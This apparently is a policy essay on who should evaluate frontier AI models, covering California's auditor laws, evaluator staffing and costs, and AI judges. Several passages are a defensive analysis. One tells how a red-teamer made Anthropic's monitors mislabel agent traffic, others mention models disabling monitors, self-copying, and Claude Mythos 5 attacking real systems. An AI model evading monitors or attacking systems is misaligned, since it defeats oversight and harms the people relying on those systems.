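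An AI body with members and money but no legal backing would be much weaker, because a developer whose model failed could leave and release it anyway. The founding companies could also write tests that suited their own methods and burdened newcomers. Musk's idea of having developers test one another's models has a similar problem. Rivals have the skill and a strong reason to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them or to use the testing to learn how the model works.

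Brundage and colleagues recommend an auditor of auditors modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The board sets rules for auditors of companies that sell shares to the public. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or bar those that do poor work. It is still vulnerable to capture by the firms it oversees. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a case that involved former board staff, who had helped it learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine next.

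An AI version could catch careless auditors, but it would not by itself set a limit on how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Accountants have separate rules for preparing accounts and for auditing them, written by different bodies, but AI has neither set of rules. If legislators created only the inspectors, auditors could follow every procedure correctly and still have no threshold to judge a model against.

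No single body should do the whole job. A public authority should set the limit on risk, because people outside the companies bear much of the harm and most of them will never sit on a technical committee. A faster technical body, such as CAISI or the network, could revise the tests every few months without reopening the debate over how much risk is acceptable. Inspectors could check the auditors. If the work is split this way, each body may blame another when a model causes harm, so the law would have to specify who can delay a release.

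### What California's laws on auditors do

California has started with the auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisation". A California Assembly analysis, *SB 813*, likens these organisations to "super-auditors" who can judge whether a system does more than the legal minimum.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for this status, what they must show, and when they can lose it. Applicants have to demonstrate technical expertise and independence, and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Once designated, auditors report each year on their methods and on any change in their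 funding that affects their independence. They may redact secrets from these reports if they describe and justify each redaction.

The agency also has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The law itself contains no test or pass mark, so two designated organisations could assess the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions.

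In April 2025, an earlier version of the bill offered companies immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and to seek one that was easy to get. A later version would have created a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary standards, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the enacted law, a court can treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

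AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law. They can't negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

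A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of the work in a broad evaluation falls outside that definition. A team that measures whether a model helps novices attack a water company, without checking compliance with any California law, would apparently not need to register.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or forbids the release of a model that an auditor has criticised. SB 813 states explicitly that no one has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or running an AI system in California. Senator McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary. In contrast, the governor of Illinois signed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework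 for third party AI auditors* (2026). A state that wanted real evaluation would need both an audit requirement like Illinois's and work like California's on who is fit to carry out the audits.

### What Newsom's expert group recommended

Newsom seems to have decided within weeks that the two laws were not enough. Later in September, he issued an executive order that sped up work on both and convened four experts to recommend further changes. They were Jason Goldman, a former White House official; Rob Reich, a political theorist; Alondra Nelson, a sociologist; and Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for regulatory markets closely resembles the system of verification organisations.

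The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on 18 November. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it, the report recommends that:

- The state, rather than the companies, sets baseline safety standards.
- Independent bodies test and verify systems throughout training, development and deployment.
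- Companies report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

This would establish who decides far more clearly than SB 813 does. But according to Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), the report deliberately left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Bullock found that encouraging. The selection and payment of verifiers is also the part most likely to go wrong, since auditors in Gujarat reported honestly after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

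By early December California had proposed new laws but passed none. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, had urged Governor Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed him, promised to work with the legislature from January and said companies "do not get to grade their own safety". White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that legislators introduced several bills on 7 December for the regular session, which starts in earnest on 4 January 2027.

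Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to admit state-assigned embedded evaluators. Because this threshold is based on research spending, it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing on sale yet. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the bill would widen the definition of a critical incident to include recent cases of lost control.

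A second bill, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research, and could limit how fast capabilities grow. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the two bills carry out the November recommendations and in places exceed them. He strongly endorses AB 1, though he expects it to need technical fixes. He also reports support from individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their support is encouraging, but an employer that welcomes evaluators in general may still oppose a bill that lets the state choose them.

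AB 1 deals only with catastrophic risk. If it passed unchanged, California would have a serious answer to the question of who evaluates those risks, but the disagreement over bias, environmental damage and most other social harms would remain.

### Agreement between countries

Governments can share evaluations without having the same laws. A developer could run one agreed test and send the result to ten countries, some of which might require it while others might only publish it. The UK's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI could help. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact, which would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other things. Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes China.

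The compact will matter for evaluation only if its wording is specific. If countries promise "appropriate" independent checks, each can decide that its present arrangements are appropriate. They would achieve more by naming two or three tests that every member will run on its leading models, under written conditions and with public results.

Even that may be too much for the United States and China to begin with. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 without agreeing on any standard. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is valuable but involves no testing of AI models. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons are hard to share, because good questions reveal what an attacker needs to know and a strong result reveals what a country's models can do. Tests of whether a model disables its monitors or copies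 itself without permission reveal much less, and neither government wants such a model. Researchers from both countries already agree in the Singapore Consensus that such work is worth doing.

### How to recognise real agreement

Researchers could test whether people agree on a standard by asking them to judge the same evidence. They could prepare 20 anonymous files, each describing a model's test results, safeguards and intended use, and ask separate panels drawn from developers, government institutes, outside evaluators and the public whether each model was acceptable to release. This would be a better test of agreement than a joint statement, because people can sign the same statement and still disagree about every model.

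If two panels each rejected half of the 20 models at random, they would agree on about 10 by chance. Agreement on 12 would therefore mean little, because it is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement on 18 would be four-fifths of the way, and would suggest that a common standard was achievable.

The panels should also estimate how likely each model is to cause serious harm. If they give similar estimates but different verdicts, they disagree about how much risk is tolerable. More research won't settle that, so a legislature or another public authority would have to set the limit. If their estimates are far apart, funders should pay for better tests first.

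Developers' conduct would be stronger evidence of agreement than any exercise. So far, companies have mostly applied thresholds they wrote themselves. Agreement will be real when a developer holds back a model because it failed someone else's standard, even though the company's own policy would have allowed its release.

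## Whether expertise and money can stretch to routine use

Even if every government and developer agreed on a standard, they would need enough people to test models against it. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Many thousands of firms also use AI that should be tested, although most of that work requires more common skills.

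### The size of the field

The field has grown from a very small base. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed only six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks, though it described the list as incomplete. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum: METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and a Princeton group called HAL. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

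Most AI risk evaluators are small. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 people in January. METR had 35 by August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. The UK's AISI is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less. The private evaluators also specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks and Transluce on the inner workings of models. Developers share confidential information with outsiders mostly for work on weapons, cyberattacks or deception, so presumably few people have experience of assessing emotional dependence from inside a company.

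Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same few organisations appear repeatedly.

Beth Barnes of METR told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but is limited by the supply of people. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and describes its base pay as "competitive with top AI labs". The pay gap between METR and AI developers is therefore probably smaller in salaries than in shares. METR is funded by donations and has no shares to give, while an engineer at a developer that has just gone public, as Anthropic has, may own shares worth far more than a year's pay.

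Maurice Chiodo said in his interview with Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, which would make the shortage worse. An organisation of 20 people can't include a specialist in every part of building a frontier model. But the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Financial auditors examine oil companies without employing a geologist for every oilfield, because they can hire one when the work requires it. An evaluator can also check that a company's monitoring records are complete without being able to build the monitor. Chiodo's rule makes most sense for technical judgements, such as whether a training task rewards cheating, because someone who has never trained a model could easily miss the problem.

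### How many evaluators routine use would take

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people at one company for four months on one main question, gives a rough unit for an estimate. This one is an illustration, and it assumes that:

- Six companies take part, the number that signed the White House accord.
- Each company has one team for each of the four risk categories.
- Each team has six people and investigates one question at a time.
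- The teams work all year, and a new assessment begins as soon as the last one ends.

Six people times four categories times six companies makes 144 evaluators. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Evaluators |
| --- | --- |
| None | 144 |
| One four-month assessment per category and company each year, so that a team can do three a year | 48 |
| One six-week assessment per category and company each year, so that a team can do eight a year | 18 |
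| One manager or engineer to support every two evaluators | 216 |
| Three questions at once in each category | 432 |
| Twenty companies instead of six | 480 |

The six-week figure comes from the length of Transluce's pilot. Six weeks looks affordable, but nobody would be watching a given risk at a given company for the other 46 weeks of the year. Very small teams can still be useful. GovAI describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the system mislabel the traffic of internal AI agents, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. By contrast, the team from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. It couldn't query the model involved and had to leave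 much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

For a broad evaluation, 432 people is probably a better estimate than 144, because the misuse category alone includes weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, which call for different experts. If the field now has 300 people, adding 432 would bring it to 732, which would take a little under three years at 40% growth a year. Moving existing staff into companies would be quicker, but they already have work. Apollo's six people are about a third of its staff, and GovAI warns that embedded work may draw people away from research and pre-release testing.

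Money for salaries is less of a problem. At $500,000 each, 432 evaluators would cost $216 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to spend at least $400 million a year together on evaluation capacity. This supports Barnes's view that people are scarcer than money, at least while donors and developers keep paying.

Continuous coverage of every risk at every leading company isn't possible in 2027, but a yearly assessment of each major risk might be. Brundage and colleagues similarly think evaluators could already provide the lower assurance levels to most frontier developers, but not the highest levels to all of them.

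### Why tests get more expensive as models improve

A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty of them would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran the test. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself, which would save money but would also mean attacking software that people rely on.

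Longer tasks also add to the cost of evaluation. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, so somebody has to time people doing the task or estimate how long they would need. METR's earlier measurements showed that the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, tasks become eight times as long in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and reported that models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

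The table shows how this would affect three kinds of test. The designs and hourly rates are invented, and the costs include only participants' pay.

| Test | Design | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks | 64-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent test with a human baseline | 50 tasks, three people per task, $100 an hour | $15,000 | $120,000 | $960,000 |
| Expert red teaming | Ten experts, ten attempts each, $200 an hour | $20,000 | $160,000 | $1.28 million |
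| Human uplift trial | 400 people, one task each, $50 an hour | $20,000 | $160,000 | $1.28 million |

The trial needs about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%. Evaluators could use fewer people if they expected a larger effect, but they would then be likely to miss a smaller effect that still mattered. They can also estimate how long a task takes instead of timing people, but this gives a less certain result.

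One way to control these costs is to run cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only when the cheap tests raise a concern. OpenAI's safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, reserves "Deep Dives" such as laboratory studies and expert red teaming for extra evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible if the cheap tests rarely miss a dangerous model, but if they miss half of the dangerous ones, those models skip the expensive tests that might have caught them.

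Harder questions also need better experts to write them. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a simple economic model to argue that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show which models are better. As models improve, useful questions must therefore get harder, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing questions that are no longer informative rises faster and faster. But they assume this acceleration instead of deriving it, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company with a platform for such experts. It seems right that the cost will rise, but how quickly is uncertain.

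Money can't remove every limit on evaluators. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and often share a single connection with a cap on its use. If 50 tasks take an agent eight hours each, running every task ten times takes 4,000 hours. With ten agents running at once, that is nearly 17 days. In a five-day window, evaluators would finish 30% of the runs, however many staff they had.

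Evaluators who hold developers' secrets also have to pay for security. In March 2026 thieves stole one of METR's access keys and ran up a large bill, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A five-person organisation would struggle to do the same. This is one reason for evaluators to work on a developer's premises, using its equipment.

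### Accreditation and training

Accreditation formally recognises that an evaluator is competent and independent. If it has several tiers, it can help a small number of experts cover more evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for specialities such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. An accredited biologist could then write a test and interpret the results, while less experienced colleagues ran the test.

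Accreditation could reduce the supply of evaluators before it increases it. If a law allowed only fully accredited evaluators to work and 100 had qualified by the first deadline, the other few hundred would have to stop. California's registry doesn't become compulsory until 2029, which leaves time to avoid this. The examinations should also test practical skill. Candidates could have a week to find a fault planted in a model, which would reveal more than an essay on audit principles.

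Universities are the largest untapped source of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. If 400 of them gave a fifth of their time, they would add the equivalent of 80 full-time evaluators. They would be better suited to designing tests and marking difficult answers than to embedded work, which requires someone to be there when an alarm goes off. Many hope to work for a developer one day, so they would need the same conflict-of-interest rules as other evaluators.

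Experienced supervisors may run out before trainees do. If two people in every team of six must have led an evaluation before, 144 of the estimated 432 evaluators will need that experience. No course can provide it quickly, because people learn this work mostly by doing it alongside someone experienced. A training fund should therefore pay experienced evaluators for their teaching time, as well as funding course places.

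### Large audit firms and safe harbours

Large audit and security firms have thousands of trained staff. Many companies, including some leading AI developers, already hire firms to check ordinary computer security against established standards. Those firms could take on much of the information security category, along with records, governance and staff interviews. In the base estimate, if they did two-thirds of the security work, AI specialists would have to supply 120 evaluators instead of 144. The specialists would still have to judge risks specific to AI, such as theft of the files that contain a model.

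Brundage and colleagues warn that when several organisations share an audit, each may assume another is responsible for a problem. One named lead could sign the final report and list who checked what. Large firms such as Accenture also sell other services to the developers they would audit, which creates a conflict of interest. If specialists are scarce, a government may be tempted to accept conflicts it would otherwise refuse.

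Lawsuits could deter evaluators from taking on the most dangerous systems. An auditor who charges a $500,000 fee and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion claim has an expected loss of $1 million, twice the fee. Independent researchers' tests may break a developer's terms of use, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them.

A safe harbour would protect both groups as long as they acted in good faith, disclosed faults responsibly and didn't misuse confidential data. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover lawsuits as well as loss of access, but they worry that it could leave no one liable for harm. If a chatbot harmed a patient, the developer might blame the auditor who had approved it, the auditor might claim protection under the safe harbour, and the patient would get nothing. The simplest solution would be to keep the developer fully liable and protect the auditor only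 for work that met a published standard.

Developers can offer much of this protection now by publishing rules for testing and promising not to retaliate. That would cost them little, and it would let more outsiders look for faults that anyone can find by using the product. But it wouldn't provide any of the staff that embedded teams need.

### Government institutes and shared tools

The best argument for public money is that a good test benefits many people who never pay for it. In the model Esposito and Zhang use, a private producer invests only while its own share of the benefit covers the cost. If a test is worth $10 million to the public and its maker can collect a tenth of that, the maker won't spend more than $1 million on it. A government institute can pay for the rest. It can also hold sensitive test questions about weapons that a private firm shouldn't keep. AISI's size shows that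 a government can recruit for this work when it decides to.

Even an institute with 100 technical staff can't cover six companies continuously. It would do more good by building tests that other evaluators can run and checking a sample of their results. Governments can also cut budgets or change priorities, which could leave a country that relied entirely on its institute without evaluations.

GovAI recommends standard contracts and shared methods, which would save evaluators effort, as shared software such as AISI's Inspect already does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

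Published test questions end up in training data, so Esposito and Zhang want evaluators to publish their procedures but keep the questions in a protected, regularly renewed pool. Smaller evaluators could have a model tested on the pool and receive the scores without seeing the questions. Whoever ran the pool would have considerable power over the field, so an outside body would need to inspect it.

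### Evaluation by AI

AI could save more labour than all the other remedies together. If a company has 100,000 records of what its AI agents did, one person reading them at five minutes each would need more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An AI judge could read them all and flag the 2,000 most suspicious. People would then read those, plus 3,000 chosen at random from the other 98,000, which would take about 420 hours, or 5% of the time needed to read them all.

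People need to check the random sample because the records the judge flags don't show how many problems it missed. If they find no problems in those 3,000 records, they can say with 95% confidence that the judge missed problems in no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the rest, or roughly 100 records.

A second AI judge is a much weaker check if it has the same faults as the first. Suppose each judge misses 10% of the bad records. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if the second judge misses 80% of the records the first one missed, 8% get past both, and the judges' agreement may reassure the evaluators. The risk is greatest when a model judges a copy of itself. During its attack on real systems, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, and a second copy might well accept that description.

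AI also seems better at running evaluations than at designing them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results date from November 2026 and could change within a few months, so METR should repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

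For now, evaluators can reasonably let AI run tests, sort records and mark answers to questions that have a clear solution. People should choose the questions, decide difficult cases and measure how often the AI judge is wrong, preferably by planting known problems among the records. The judge should also come from a different developer than the model it assesses, but this is a weaker safeguard than planting problems because the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

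### Small firms and countries without an institute

A small developer may not be able to afford even the lowest level of audit, which costs at least $300,000. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might give up on launching a product. A start-up that builds on another company's audited model could rely on that audit and test only what it has changed. A small company that trains its own dangerous model shouldn't be exempt just because it is small, but a government could subsidise its audit.

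Firms that only use AI need many more testers, with more ordinary skills. If 100,000 firms each needed 75 hours of testing a year, in the middle of the usual range in Singapore's pilot, the work would occupy about 5,000 people full-time. But many of those firms buy the same products. If they used 1,000 products between them, about 700 people could spend 75 hours testing each product and ten hours at each firm. The ten hours should go on what differs between firms, such as their documents and customers, because the shared test would miss problems arising from those differences.

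Countries without an institute are in a similar position to small firms. The international network's founding members included only one African country, Kenya, and none from Latin America. A developer's tests may leave out such countries' languages, laws and emergency services. Ten neighbouring countries contributing $300,000 a year each could fund a joint institute of about 15 people at $200,000 each. It could reuse the network's tests for dangerous abilities and spend most of its time on local languages and uses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and evaluators to coordinate such work, which would at least reduce duplication.

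China has skilled researchers and many frontier models, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before release. Chinese rules on data and American restrictions on technology make it hard for foreign auditors to work there. More evaluators in London or San Francisco would therefore do little to help, and China would have to train its own.

### How to tell whether capacity is the limit

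Barnes blames a shortage of people. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies take part voluntarily and evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with them. Both may be right about different cases. In Apollo's dispute with OpenAI, six evaluators were available and access was the obstacle. This single case shows that hiring more people won't always lead to more evaluation.

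Evaluators could settle much of this by publishing how many requests they turn down each year and why. If they turned down most requests for lack of staff, training should come first. If teams were waiting for permission or for a model, governments should concentrate on access.

The EU's code of practice makes an exception for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator, and their use of it is another source of evidence. The AI Office could publish how often they use it, then ask evaluators whether any developer had approached them and on what terms. If a developer offered only five days and no right to publish, its failure to find an evaluator wouldn't show that evaluators are scarce.

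A public fund could test this more directly by offering to pay for 24 four-month assessments, one for each risk category at each of the six companies, with access guaranteed in advance. If at least three qualified teams applied for most of them, capacity would not be the main limit. If half attracted no qualified team even after the fund doubled its fee, Barnes would be right, and a law requiring continuous evaluation the following year would mostly produce bad evaluations. Deception and cyberattacks would probably attract several applicants and emotional dependence hardly any, in which case the fund should spend its training money on emotional dependence first.
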